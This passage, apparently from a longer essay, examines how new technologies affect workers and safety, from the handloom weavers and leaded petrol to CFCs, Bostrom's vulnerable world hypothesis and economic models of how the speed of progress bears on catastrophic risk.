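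Allen and Crafts agree that workers' living standards rose more slowly than output per worker. By Crafts's figures, real wages rose by 27% between 1770 and 1840, while output per worker rose by 44%. *Pessimism Perpetuated* (Feinstein, 1998) also allows for unemployment, family size and the costs of living in towns, and estimates that the average working-class family's standard of living improved by less than 15% between the 1780s and the 1850s. Other historians are more optimistic. Gregory Clark's figures imply that real wages rose by 46.5% between 1780 and 1840.

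Crafts argues that wages rose slowly because there was little extra output to share. Output per worker grew by less than 0.4% a year before 1830, and steam power added almost nothing to that until later. The population was also growing so fast that, by his estimate, real wages would have fallen by about a quarter under earlier conditions. He concludes that the period is not an example of rapid labour-saving technology reducing labour's share of income. It is therefore weak evidence for either alarm or reassurance about AI, because Britain in those years did not experience the rapid automation that people now fear.

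### The handloom weavers

Automation in the cotton industry had opposite effects on weavers within forty years. In the early eighteenth century, spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours of work. Samuel Crompton's spinning mule cut this to about 2,000 hours in 1780, and powered versions cut it to 300 by about 1795. Cheap yarn created a huge demand for weavers. Weaving was easy to learn and could be done at home, and many former spinners took it up. By some accounts, weavers in the "golden age" before 1800 earned 40 shillings for a four-day week. The productivity effect outweighed the displacement because weaving was still done by hand.

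Handloom weavers' average weekly earnings then fell from 240 old pence (one pound) in 1806 to 99 in 1820 and 75 in 1830. Acemoglu and Johnson estimate that real earnings fell to about a quarter of their peak. A parliamentary committee found that a weaver's weekly income could buy 281 pounds of food around 1800 and 103 pounds around 1820, averaged over flour, oatmeal, potatoes and meat. Factory work was a limited alternative. Factories paid about 124 pence a week in 1820, hardly more than in 1806, and employed only 11,000 people in weaving, when there were 240,000 handloom weavers. Some weavers also preferred their independence to factory discipline.

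The MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative, in *What can the early Industrial Revolution teach us about technology and work* (2026), attributes the collapse to the power loom. The dates only partly support this. Handloom weavers' earnings had already fallen by 59% by 1820, when Britain had 14,150 power looms. Early power looms were barely faster than handlooms, and their advantage of as much as 7.5 to 1 came only in the mid-1820s. Much of the early fall probably happened because too many people worked in a trade that was easy to learn. The number of handloom weavers grew from 184,000 in 1806 to 240,000 in 1820. The power loom then ended any chance of recovery, and by 1850 only 43,000 handloom weavers remained.

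Crafts accepts that mechanisation was devastating for some workers. He also gives the example of threshing machines, which took away the winter earnings of many farm labourers, who responded with the "Captain Swing" riots of 1830 to 1832. But he finds new kinds of work appearing early. Lower-middle-class families, such as those of clerks and shopkeepers, rose from 8.6% of all families in 1798 to 15.4% in 1846. Acemoglu and Johnson date the spread of new tasks mostly to after 1850. Whichever date is right, new clerical jobs in London did little to help displaced workers such as middle-aged weavers in Lancashire.

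### Ricardo changes his mind

David Ricardo, one of the founders of modern economics, at first believed that workers shared in the gains from machinery. In 1817 he rejected John Barton's argument that machinery could reduce the demand for labour, and in 1819 he told the House of Commons that it did not. Two years later he added a chapter called "On Machinery" to the third edition of his *Principles*, in which he wrote that his opinion had undergone "a considerable change".

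Ricardo's new argument was roughly as follows. A manufacturer employs people to produce food and clothing, and one year moves half of them to building a machine. The finished machine earns him the same profit as before. But the country has produced less food and clothing that year, and employers use these to support workers, so he can employ fewer people. The owner's income and the workers' income can move in opposite directions. In a letter of the same year, Ricardo considered the extreme case and wrote that if machines could do all the work that people do, there would be no demand for labour.

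Acemoglu and Johnson think the weavers changed Ricardo's mind. He had entered Parliament in 1819 and sat on a committee on poor relief while weavers were protesting about their pay. The evidence is circumstantial, since nobody has found a statement in which Ricardo gives this as the reason. He also did not come to oppose machines. He wrote in the same chapter that a state could not safely discourage them, because capital would move abroad.

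### Whether bargaining power decides who gains

Acemoglu and Johnson also argue, drawing on the historian E. P. Thompson, that even a technology that increases the demand for labour may not benefit workers unless they have the power to claim a share of the gains. Workers who can choose among several employers can get most of what they add to output by threatening to leave. If they have nowhere else to go, their employer can pay them less and keep the difference. Machines may also weaken workers' position by making it easier for employers to monitor them.

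British workers had very little power in these years. Fewer than 10% of men could vote before 1832, and for most of the period the law stopped workers from bargaining together. In August 1819 troops broke up a demonstration of perhaps 60,000 people for political reform in Manchester, in what became known as the Peterloo Massacre. Average weekly pay across the cotton industry fell from 200 pence in 1806 to 108 in 1820, even though cotton was the country's fastest-growing industry.

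But if power decided how employers and workers divided income, the labour share should have fallen while workers were weak. Crafts finds that it rose slightly between 1800 and 1840. Wages also recovered too early for the theory. Allen estimates that real wages grew by 0.86% a year between 1830 and 1860, before most urban working men got the vote in 1867 and trade unions gained secure legal status in 1871. And no union could have preserved a weaver's old wage for long in competition with a loom several times as fast.

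Power probably mattered more for working conditions and compensation. Parliament rejected a minimum wage for weavers in 1808, but in 1833 it agreed to pay £20 million to compensate slave owners, who had influence in Parliament, for the loss of the people they had enslaved.

### The gains of later generations

Optimists object that this account focuses on a few bad decades. ITIF, an American think tank that favours rapid innovation, estimates in *Misunderstanding the British Industrial Revolution Is Reinforcing Technology Pessimism About AI* that median wages eventually rose at least 15- to 20-fold. It adds that war debts and bad harvests, not just machines, held wages down in the early nineteenth century.

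The long-run gain is real, and it is a strong argument against refusing machines altogether. If Britain had permanently banned the power loom, every later generation would have been poorer. However, a weaver who was 25 in 1806 was almost 60 by 1840, and higher wages for later generations did not support that weaver. Economists often count a change as an improvement if the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off, even if they never pay them. The power loom easily passes that test. Britain could have had the same looms and supported the weavers while they found other work.

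ITIF was replying to James Pethokoukis, himself an optimist about technology. He fears that today's politicians, unlike Britain's leaders, will not wait through a long lag and will slow AI down instead. If he is right, people who want rapid progress have a practical reason to compensate the losers early.

### Pay and jobs in the United States in 2026

In the third quarter of 2026, workers' pay and benefits were 49.6% of gross domestic income, the total of all incomes earned in the United States, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). 2026 is on track to be the first year since records began in 1929 in which workers received less than half. Common Dreams' *Combined Income of All US Workers Falls Below 50% of GDP* (2026) refers in its title to gross domestic product, which adds up spending rather than income but should in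 principle give the same total.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics uses a different method, which includes an estimate of what self-employed people earn from their own work. Fortune (2026) reported that the bureau's figure for the second quarter was 52.8%, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, told the magazine that pay was flat or slightly down after inflation, so growth in total income was not making up for workers' smaller share.

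AI is not the main explanation for the divergence so far. Daco thinks the productivity gains behind it largely predate the AI boom. GDN Online notes that the labour share has been falling for decades and names weaker unions and globalisation among the causes. Showing that AI was responsible would require evidence that the decline sped up as companies adopted it, especially in the industries that used it most.

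Figures on jobs come closer to such a test. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, describe a November report by RAISE US and the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market. The United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than if the 2005–2019 trend had continued. Since April 2023 white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. Companies have mostly stopped hiring rather than laid people off. In industries where AI is widespread, the entry-level share of advertised jobs in the year to June 2026 was 3% to 8% below its average since 2021. In the economy as a whole, that share hardly changed.

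The size of the gap depends on which trend researchers use. Gad Levanon's *Three Million Missing Jobs* instead extends the growth rate from 2015 to 2019, when white-collar employment rose by 1.9% a year, and finds about twice as many missing jobs. Neither trend shows what would have happened without AI. The report lists higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom as possible contributing causes. The timing supports this caution, since white-collar sectors had been losing jobs since late 2022, according to Burning Glass Institute's *Rough time for office workers* (2026). ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and few companies could have replaced staff with it within weeks.

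A better method is to compare workers in the same firm whose jobs AI affects to different degrees, because interest rates and past over-hiring should affect them similarly. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen did this with payroll records in "Canaries in the Coal Mine?" (2025) and found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations had fallen by about 13% relative to less exposed ones. AI has therefore probably reduced hiring of young people in some jobs, but the study doesn't show how many of the 1.5 million missing jobs are due to AI.

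Gene Sperling, an economic adviser to three Democratic presidents, argues that governments should keep employment high instead of relying on cash payments. He would use revenue from AI-driven productivity gains to create jobs in care, education and public services. He says workers can demand better pay and conditions when employers compete for staff. His proposal depends on whether governments can collect that revenue.

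### AI tutors

AI could spread gains more evenly if it made expensive services cheap. One example is private tuition, which rich families have always bought but most poor families could not afford.

But a cheap tutor is of little use if students let it do the work they would have learned from. In "Generative AI Can Harm Learning" (2024), Hamsa Bastani and colleagues found this pattern at a Turkish high school. Students with an ordinary chatbot did much better on practice problems, but then scored 17% lower than other students on an exam without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the harm.

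## How new technologies cause delayed or catastrophic harm

The handloom weavers knew within a few years that new machines were hurting them, but people poisoned by a technology may not find out for decades, and by then they may depend on it. The harm usually begins with a product that works and sells. Its makers profit at once, while the damage appears years later or falls on people who never bought it. By the time scientists have firm evidence, factories and jobs depend on the product, and its makers can afford to defend it.

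If a product's sales grow by 10% a year and its harm takes 20 years to appear, annual sales will be almost seven times their initial level when the first customers fall ill (1.10^20 = 6.7), and most of the illness will be still to come. If the maker's investors discount future money at 10% a year, a dollar of compensation due in 40 years costs them about two cents today (1/1.10^40 = 0.022), so the company has little financial reason to look for the harm.

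### Leaded petrol

In 1921, researchers at General Motors discovered that a compound called tetraethyl lead prevented engine "knocking", in which fuel ignites at the wrong moment and wastes power (Michigan Public, 2021). Doctors had known for centuries that lead is poisonous. Ethanol also prevented knocking, but it was too familiar to patent, while General Motors could patent the use of tetraethyl lead.

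Warnings about leaded petrol came before most drivers had used it. In October 1924 five workers at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey died of poisoning from tetraethyl lead, the petrol additive, some after violent hallucinations, and more than thirty others fell ill. The next year Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, predicted that poisoning from exhaust fumes would develop so slowly that leaded petrol would be in almost universal use before the public and the government noticed.

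The makers of leaded gasoline suspended sales in 1925 while a committee chosen by the US Surgeon General examined 252 garage workers and drivers. Within months the committee reported that it had found no good grounds for a ban. It added that slower damage might appear after longer exposure and asked the government to keep studying the question, but the government did not.

For the next four decades, the leading researcher on the subject was Robert Kehoe, medical adviser to the company that sold the additive. Kehoe argued that the body naturally absorbs and excretes lead, and that it does no harm below a certain level. Part of his evidence was the lead found in Mexican farmers who lived far from traffic, but they ate from lead-glazed pottery. He insisted that critics prove harm before anyone restricted the fuel. That standard prevailed in practice, while the industry paid for most of the research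 that might have shown harm.

Independent evidence came late. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson calculated that Americans carried about 100 times the natural amount of lead. In 1979 Herbert Needleman and colleagues found that children with more lead in their milk teeth scored about four points lower on IQ tests. The Irish Times' *UN hosts online celebration to mark end of leaded petrol* dates the evidence of catastrophic effects to the 1970s, when almost all petrol contained lead, while NDTV's *Leaded Petrol Use Eradicated Globally, Will Prevent 1.2 Million Premature Deaths* (2021) dates the first concerns to 1924. Both dates are right, because high doses killed factory workers within days, while the effects of low doses on a whole population were harder to show. That required large studies and a comparison group with little exposure, and by then hardly anyone qualified.

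Another technology helped to remove the lead. From 1975 most new American cars had catalytic converters, which clean exhaust gases and which lead ruins, so filling stations had to offer unleaded petrol. The average level of lead in Americans' blood fell by 78% between the late 1970s and about 1990. Poorer countries took longer. Smithsonian magazine's *Leaded Gasoline Use in Vehicles Has Now Officially Ended Worldwide* puts the number of countries still using leaded petrol at 117 less than twenty years before the end. Innospec, a company that made the additive, admitted in 2010 that it had bribed officials in Indonesia and Iraq to keep buying it. Algeria sold the last leaded petrol for cars in July 2021, almost 97 years after the deaths in New Jersey. (Many small aircraft still burn leaded fuel.)

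The UN Environment Programme estimates that ending the use of leaded petrol prevents more than 1.2 million premature deaths and saves $2.44 trillion each year. Nobody can count these deaths individually, because lead raises the risk of heart disease and stroke, which also have other causes. East Coast Radio's *Leaded petrol runs out of gas, century after first warnings* traces the dollar figure to a 2010 study led by scientists at California State University, Northridge. The weakest part of the dollar figure is the value of lower crime. Anthony Higney, Nick Hanley and Mirko Moro reviewed the research on lead and crime in 2022, found signs that journals had favoured positive results, and attributed between 7% and 28% of the fall in American homicide to falling lead levels.

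The damage to intelligence is better established. Petroleum Australia's *Official end to use of leaded petrol* mentions studies suggesting a loss of 5 to 10 IQ points. Michael McFarland, Matt Hauer and Aaron Reuben estimated in 2022 that leaded petrol had lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by an average of 2.6 points, and of those born in the late 1960s by 5.9 points. The 5-to-10-point range therefore fits the most exposed generations better than the population as a whole.

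### Chlorofluorocarbons

Thomas Midgley, who led the work on leaded petrol at General Motors, also led the team that developed chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) as refrigerants in 1928. Refrigerators then contained gases such as methyl chloride and sulphur dioxide, and leaks had killed people in their homes. CFCs do not burn and are barely toxic, so by the tests of the time they were exceptionally safe. Manufacturers later used them in aerosol sprays and foams as well.

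CFCs had been in use for more than forty years before anyone warned that they could destroy ozone, which absorbs ultraviolet light that would otherwise cause skin cancer and damage crops. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland pointed out that CFCs are so stable that they drift intact into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits them and releases chlorine. The chlorine destroys ozone, and the reaction regenerates the chlorine, so a single atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978 because of this prediction. In 1985 Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by about a third.

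Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. It initially required rich countries only to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century, but its members tightened it as the evidence improved. Rich countries stopped producing CFCs by 1996 and poorer ones by 2010, apart from small exemptions. In 2009, Paul Newman and colleagues simulated a world without these controls and found that it would have lost two-thirds of its ozone by 2065. Scientists now expect Antarctic ozone to return to its 1980 level at about that time.

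The response to CFCs is very close to the error correction that optimists count on. Scientists found the harm while most of it was still avoidable, and companies replaced CFCs with little disruption to their customers. The correction has also lasted. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues detected new emissions of a banned CFC. Other scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China, and the emissions soon fell.

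### Why lead took so much longer

| | Leaded petrol | CFCs |
|---|---|---|
| First sold | 1923 | early 1930s |
| First warnings of harm to the public | 1920s | 1974 |
| Global treaty limiting use | none | 1987 |
| Last countries stopped | 2021 | 2010 |

Regulators dealt with CFCs far more quickly than with lead, even though the warning about lead came early and the one about CFCs came late. One reason is that university and government scientists studied the ozone layer, and no company could delay their results for forty years.

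The companies also had different interests. DuPont, the largest maker of CFCs, could sell substitutes and accepted limits more readily once its competitors faced them too. The makers of tetraethyl lead had no comparable replacement to sell, because refineries could improve petrol by other means.

Geography also helped, because CFCs released anywhere thin the ozone layer everywhere, so rich countries could not protect their own citizens without the help of poor ones. The rich countries set up a fund to pay for substitutes, and the treaty restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed outside it. Lead from exhaust, however, settles mostly near roads, so a country that banned leaded petrol solved most of its own problem and had less reason to pay for a solution elsewhere.

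There was also some luck. In his 1995 Nobel lecture, Paul Crutzen, who shared the prize with Molina and Rowland, pointed out that industry might have developed compounds of bromine instead of chlorine. Bromine is about 100 times as destructive to ozone, atom for atom. Crutzen thought this could have caused a catastrophic ozone hole everywhere and in all seasons by the 1970s, before anybody was prepared for it.

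### The urn of inventions

Luck of this kind is the subject of Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions and grey ones are moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He thinks humanity has drawn no black ball so far because it has been lucky, not because it has been careful. People have no way of putting a ball back, since they cannot un-invent anything. (The mathematician John von Neumann had voiced a related fear about technology in 1955.)

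Bostrom's main thought experiment, "easy nukes", starts in 1933, when the physicist Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction. It later turned out that a bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a battery, a metal object and some glass had been enough.

In Bostrom's scenario, Szilard could not have contained the secret. Colleagues would have ignored a plea to stop publishing unless he explained the reason, and explaining it would have spread the idea. If he had persuaded President Roosevelt to ban nuclear physics, dismissed physicists would have wondered why, and some would have worked out the reason. After several cities were destroyed, governments might have tried to confiscate all glass and batteries, but people would have hidden some. In Bostrom's optimistic version, survivors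 abandon the cities and live without electricity under constant surveillance. In the pessimistic one, factions fight nuclear civil wars until nobody can build a bomb.

The vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". That is Bostrom's name for a world like the present one, which has three features:

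- States cannot reliably stop every individual or small group from committing acts that almost everyone condemns.
- No institution can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake.
- People's motives vary widely. Many act out of self-interest, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, now about 1.2 billion people, or a drop in world output of more than half lasting over a decade. He set the threshold far below existential catastrophe because losses at the threshold would already justify drastic prevention.

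### Four kinds of vulnerability

Bostrom uses "easy nukes" to represent technologies that let individuals or small groups cause mass destruction. He thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would use such a weapon and could not be deterred. In a population of about 8 billion, that is at least 8,000 people. The easier a weapon is to make, the less damage each use needs to do to endanger civilisation. If a team of five needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive, but if the same effort produced a pathogen that could kill billions, one successful team would be enough to put civilisation in danger.

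In Bostrom's "safe first strike" scenario, the danger comes from a few powerful states. By the mid-1960s both superpowers had nuclear forces, including missiles on submarines, that could survive an attack and retaliate, so neither could gain much by striking first. Bostrom imagines a technology that makes submarines easy to track. Each side would then fear a disarming attack and might strike first to avoid one, even if neither wanted a war.

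In the "worse global warming" scenario, millions of people each do something slightly harmful because it benefits them, and the total harm is devastating, even without terrorists or generals. Leaded petrol and CFCs caused harm this way on a smaller scale. Bostrom imagines an action that saves each person some fraction of their annual income but causes civilisation to collapse if half the world takes it. He guesses that a saving of less than 1% might be enough to tempt that many people. This could happen if the climate were several times as sensitive to carbon dioxide, or, he suggests, if CFCs had been far more useful to industry and had severe, delayed effects on the climate.

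"Surprising strangelets" covers accidents that even careful and cooperative people would cause because they underestimate a hidden risk. The name refers to a hypothetical form of matter that, if a physics experiment produced it, might convert the Earth into more of itself. Physicists consider this extraordinarily unlikely. Bostrom uses nuclear testing to show that risk calculations can go wrong. In 1942 Edward Teller worried that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and his colleagues correctly calculated that it would not. But before the Castle Bravo test of 1954, scientists predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons because they wrongly assumed that one of the two forms of lithium in the bomb would not contribute. The actual yield was 15 megatons.

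### When the first error is final

People can correct an error only if some of them survive it and have time to notice the harm, agree on a response and carry it out before the damage becomes irreversible. With CFCs this took 22 years, from the warning in 1974 to the end of production in rich countries in 1996. That was quick enough because ozone loss builds up over decades. A response that slow would come much too late for a pathogen that spread around the world in months.

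Some "black balls", Bostrom's term for technologies that would by default destroy the civilisation that invents them, would give a warning first. He expects that the public would accept extreme measures after "easy nukes", nuclear weapons simple enough for small groups to build, destroyed a few cities. But a single release of a sufficiently deadly pathogen might leave no chance to respond. He adds that people could have only hours or days between recognising a danger and needing protection against it, while an international agreement can take decades. Governments have accepted since the 1950s that nuclear war could destroy them, yet they still have about 12,000 warheads. Bostrom counts the Montreal Protocol as a success, but considers the response to climate change a poor sign for harder problems.

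In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), the physicist Michael Nielsen writes that for most of his life he believed in pursuing science aggressively and restricting only obviously harmful applications. Under that principle, a government bans leaded petrol but leaves basic chemistry alone. Nielsen says this makes sense in what he calls a friendly world, where a discovery that almost inevitably ends civilisation is extremely unlikely. He now doubts that it will always make sense, because in a vulnerable world basic research itself might reveal an easy way to destroy civilisation.

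### Whether the urn contains a black ball

Nobody has shown that a black ball exists. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a 2018 blog post with almost the same title as Bostrom's paper, the economist Robin Hanson wrote that he had yet to see data showing small groups becoming more destructive over time. He cited the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone could kill no more people than someone could 200 or 2,000 years earlier. Hanson also quoted Anders Sandberg, a colleague of Bostrom's, who had found no strong trend in the damage done by small groups. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had trained scientists and a lot of money, but its 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway killed about a dozen people.

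Bostrom replies that he did not set out to prove the hypothesis. He considers it an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He told Gulan Media, in *Professor Nick Bostrom to Gulan*, that AI and biotechnology are still "at least a little bit off" from making civilisation this vulnerable. In *The Path to Utopia, with Nick Bostrom*, Spencer Greenberg's Clearer Thinking interview rebroadcast by The Cognitive Revolution, he named AI tools for designing biological weapons as one of the most likely sources of a black ball.

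Hanson's point is good evidence against a gradual trend already being under way, but weaker evidence against a sudden break. A graph of the destructive power of bombs, drawn in 1930, would not have predicted the atomic bomb of 1945. Nielsen illustrates this with an imaginary planet that has a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sands made of magnesium dust. Fire would be almost unknown there, and its inhabitants would think a planet-wide fire absurd until they learned enough chemistry to start one.

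A hypothesis that is consistent with any record of safety can't settle policy by itself. The case for a particular restriction has to rest on specific potential dangers, such as engineered pathogens or mirror bacteria, which are hypothetical microbes built from mirror-image molecules.

### Inventions that protect against other inventions

In *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, Maxwell Tabarrok objects to the simplest version of the urn, in which each draw is independent, because real inventions change each other's effects. Cheap vaccines and better masks could make an engineered pathogen much less dangerous, and a vaccine that arrives before the pathogen prevents the vulnerability entirely. If every black ball has an antidote, Tabarrok argues, it is safer to draw many balls at once.

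Suppose an urn holds ten balls, including one black ball and its antidote. If people draw one ball at a time, the black ball comes out before the antidote half the time. If they draw five at a time, the two come out together 4/9 of the time, and the black ball comes out before the antidote 5/18 of the time, or about 28%.

Bostrom already allows for part of this in his paper. He writes that protective technology can close a vulnerability, and he proposes a modified urn in which strings connect some of the balls. However, he doubts that every danger has an antidote, and gives nuclear explosions as a possible exception. Much of his disagreement with Tabarrok is over Tabarrok's assumption that a civilisation with every possible technology would be safe.

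The calculation also counts an antidote as effective from the day it is invented. Ethanol could already prevent engine knock when General Motors chose lead, yet drivers used leaded gasoline for a century. Whether an antidote reaches people in time depends on factories, prices and politics as well as on discovery.

Milan Ćirković, one of the researchers behind the "anthropic shadow" argument, objects to treating the draws as random. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, he proposes that researchers map which technologies depend on which others, so that they can find dangerous branches in advance. Bostrom accepts that people sometimes have clues to a ball's colour, but warns that risk assessment can itself reveal dangerous information. A good map of black balls would also help anyone who wanted to develop such a technology. On Nielsen's magnesium planet, people would have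 had to learn the chemistry that made the fire possible before they could map the danger.

### Surveillance as a remedy

Bostrom considers stopping all technological development unrealistic, and so harmful that it would itself be an existential catastrophe. He concludes that only two changes would protect civilisation against most black balls: policing that could stop almost any individual from preparing an attack, and global governance strong enough to make states cooperate.

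To show what such policing might involve, he describes a "high-tech panopticon" in which everyone wears a "freedom tag", a collar with cameras and microphones. Software analyses the recordings and alerts officers to suspicious behaviour. He calculates that the system would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world output.

Critics answer that this remedy could be as harmful as the dangers it is meant to prevent. Tabarrok notes that states, not lone individuals, have committed the largest killings in history, and that a world government with these powers would have to suppress dissent to survive. *On the vulnerable world hypothesis*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the danger of totalitarian "lock-in", a tyranny that nobody can remove. Hanson complains that Bostrom looked harder for new benefits of stronger government than for new dangers.

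Ćirković adds that totalitarian rule may create the people the surveillance is supposed to catch. His example is Ye Wenjie, a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, who invites an alien invasion after the Cultural Revolution destroys her family. He therefore wants governments to resist totalitarian movements and deradicalise their followers.

Bostrom argued that shrinking the "apocalyptic residual", the people who would cause mass destruction if they could, would help only a little. Halving it might cut the risk from technologies like "easy nukes" by 5% or 10%, because nobody knows whether devastation would require thousands of attackers or just one. If the number required could span five orders of magnitude, each equally likely, halving the number of potential attackers would change the outcome only about 6% of the time (log10 2 / 5 = 0.06).

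Bostrom answers the charge that he advocates the panopticon by saying that he gave it an Orwellian name on purpose. His paper offers one reason for surveillance and does not judge whether the reasons against it are stronger. In the interview with Greenberg carried by The Cognitive Revolution, he said that he instinctively sides with individuals who resist the state but is agnostic about what would be best. He also argues that a system built carefully in calm times might prevent a worse one built in a panic. The earlier system's designers could require several independent bodies to approve each use and could limit what any official sees.

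Those safeguards would have to hold for as long as the system existed, against governments that controlled the police. Surveillance would also do little about "safe first strike", where the states are the danger, and Bostrom concedes that it might make wars between them worse. The case for a global panopticon therefore depends on a danger that is likely and impossible to contain by narrower means, and nobody has yet identified such a danger.

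Bostrom and van der Merwe, in *How vulnerable is the world?* (2021), suggest starting with such narrower means. For example, a few closely monitored companies could supply DNA to order, so that the public could not buy synthesis machines. They accept that such measures cover only some of the possible dangers and may protect people only for a time.

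## Whether faster progress raises or lowers the total risk of catastrophe

A temporary safeguard is more useful if the dangerous period is short. Accelerationists can therefore argue for faster progress without relying on the benefits of technology. They can say that the world is already dangerous, so people should get through the danger quickly. Whether they are right depends on how the danger arises.

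State risk is danger that accumulates as long as the world stays at a given level of technology. While countries keep nuclear missiles on alert, for example, every year brings another chance of accidental war. Transition risk comes from adopting a new technology, however long the world waits to do so. If the first superintelligence had a 10% chance of killing everyone when its makers switched it on, waiting 20 years would not lower that chance unless they used the time to make it safer.

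In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom distinguished state risk from transition risk, which he called "step risk". He judged the state risk of a world without advanced AI to be low compared with the step risk from AI. According to *Superintelligence 27*, part of an online reading guide to the book, this was a big reason he thought rapid progress in computer hardware was undesirable.

Suppose the world faces a 1% risk of catastrophe every year for 50 years, then takes a final step that carries a 10% risk of catastrophe, and is safe afterwards. Its chance of surviving is about 54% (0.99^50 × 0.9). If progress is twice as fast, the dangerous period lasts 25 years, and the chance rises to about 70% (0.99^25 × 0.9). But faster progress may also make the final step more dangerous, perhaps because engineers have less time for testing. If the risk of that step rises from 10% to 30%, the chance of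 survival falls back to about 54%.

Faster progress helps much less if the world is safer to begin with. With a state risk of 0.1% a year, doubling the speed of progress raises the chance of survival only from about 86% to 88%, and the gain disappears if the step risk rises from 10% to just over 12%.

### Adding up the risk

The same reasoning applies when the hazard rate changes as technology advances. Let h(A) be the hazard rate at technology level A, and let s be the speed of progress. The world takes a time dA/s to pass through a small stretch of progress dA, so

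total state risk = ∫ h(A)/s dA.

The hazard rate is the risk of catastrophe per unit of time. If it depends only on the level of technology, doubling the speed of progress at every level halves the total hazard over time. If this total is X, the chance of survival is e^(−X), so halving it from 0.5 to 0.25 raises the chance of survival from 61% to 78%. If the hazard rate does not fall toward zero fast enough, X is infinite and catastrophe is eventually certain.

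Transition risk, the risk that comes from developing new technologies, does not shrink just because progress is faster. If each new technology carries a fixed risk, doubling the speed doubles the yearly risk but halves the number of years, so the total stays the same. If developing several technologies at once is more dangerous than developing them one at a time, the total grows with speed. For instance, if the yearly risk rises with the square of the speed, doubling the speed quadruples the yearly risk for half as many years, which doubles the total.

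### Why richer societies might be safer

Leopold Aschenbrenner, then at Columbia University and later at OpenAI, built an economic model of the risk of catastrophe in *Existential Risk and Growth*, first drafted in 2019. The main result of the 2020 version was that risk first rises and then falls as an economy grows, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve. In the model, faster growth raised the risk at first but improved the chances of surviving in the long run. But catastrophe might be impossible to avert if danger increased steeply with the size of the economy and research soon yielded diminishing returns.

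Risk falls in the model because people are willing to spend a larger share of their income on safety as they get richer. They gain less from buying more things, and they have more to lose by dying. The economist Charles Jones had developed this idea in "Life and Growth" (2016), in which inventors can work either on ordinary products or on ones that save lives. Under common assumptions about what people want, a rich enough society accepts slower growth in return for safety. As evidence, Jones pointed to the growing share of American spending and research that goes to health. Health spending rose from about 5% of the country's output in 1960 to more than 17% when his paper appeared.

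Matt Clancy writes in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) that models of this kind seem consistent with the data. But a heart operation benefits the person who pays for it, while spending to prevent an engineered pandemic protects everyone, including those who pay nothing. Each country therefore has a reason to let others pay. Rising health budgets show that rich people want to live longer, but they are weaker evidence that rich societies will pay to prevent a global catastrophe.

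### Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model

The economist Philip Trammell later joined the project, and he and Aschenbrenner rebuilt the model (Trammell and Aschenbrenner 2024). In the new version, a planner decides at each moment how much of society's possible consumption to give up for safety, for instance by banning a risky process or paying for systems that detect pandemics. The hazard rate rises with the level of technology, A, and falls as people give up more consumption. It is proportional to A^α × x^β, where x is the fraction of possible consumption that people keep.

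They assume that β is greater than α, so a society could always reduce its risk without becoming poorer by putting all its additional output into safety. Without this assumption, society could avoid catastrophe only by letting consumption fall towards zero.

At first the planner gives up no consumption for safety, because people are poor and the future looks less valuable, so the hazard rate rises with technology. Past a certain level of wealth, the planner gives up more and more consumption, and the hazard rate falls. Whether it falls fast enough depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. If γ is above 1, the hazard rate summed over all time is finite, so humanity has some chance of lasting indefinitely. If γ is exactly 1, the hazard rate falls too slowly (roughly as 1 divided by time), and if γ is below 1, it levels off above zero, so in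 both cases catastrophe is eventually certain.

Macroeconomists usually put γ above 1, but evidence on how people value their own safety is mixed. In the model, the value that a rich society places on a life grows by about γ% for each 1% rise in consumption. Dora Costa and Matthew Kahn estimated in 2004 that the value American workers put on their lives grew by 1.5% to 1.7% for each 1% rise in national income per person between 1940 and 1980, which would satisfy the condition. W. Kip Viscusi and Joseph Aldy reviewed studies from ten countries in 2003 and found an increase of only 0.5% to 0.6%, which would be too low. Costa and Kahn's method fits the model better because it follows one country as it becomes richer.

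Trammell and Aschenbrenner also ran a simulation that starts in 1949, with γ at 1.5 and a present hazard rate of 0.1% a year. In it, risk peaks about 25 years from now, and humanity's chance of long-term survival is about 65%. They chose several of the values for illustration, so these results are not a forecast.

In the simulation, a sudden leap of ten years' progress raises the chance of survival by only 0.7 percentage points. If the leap carried a risk of more than about 1.1%, it would do more harm than good. Under the paper's formula, the hazard rate eventually falls by just 0.4% a year, so most of the danger comes after the peak and is spread over centuries. Bringing the peak forward by a decade therefore avoids little of it.

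### The safest speed

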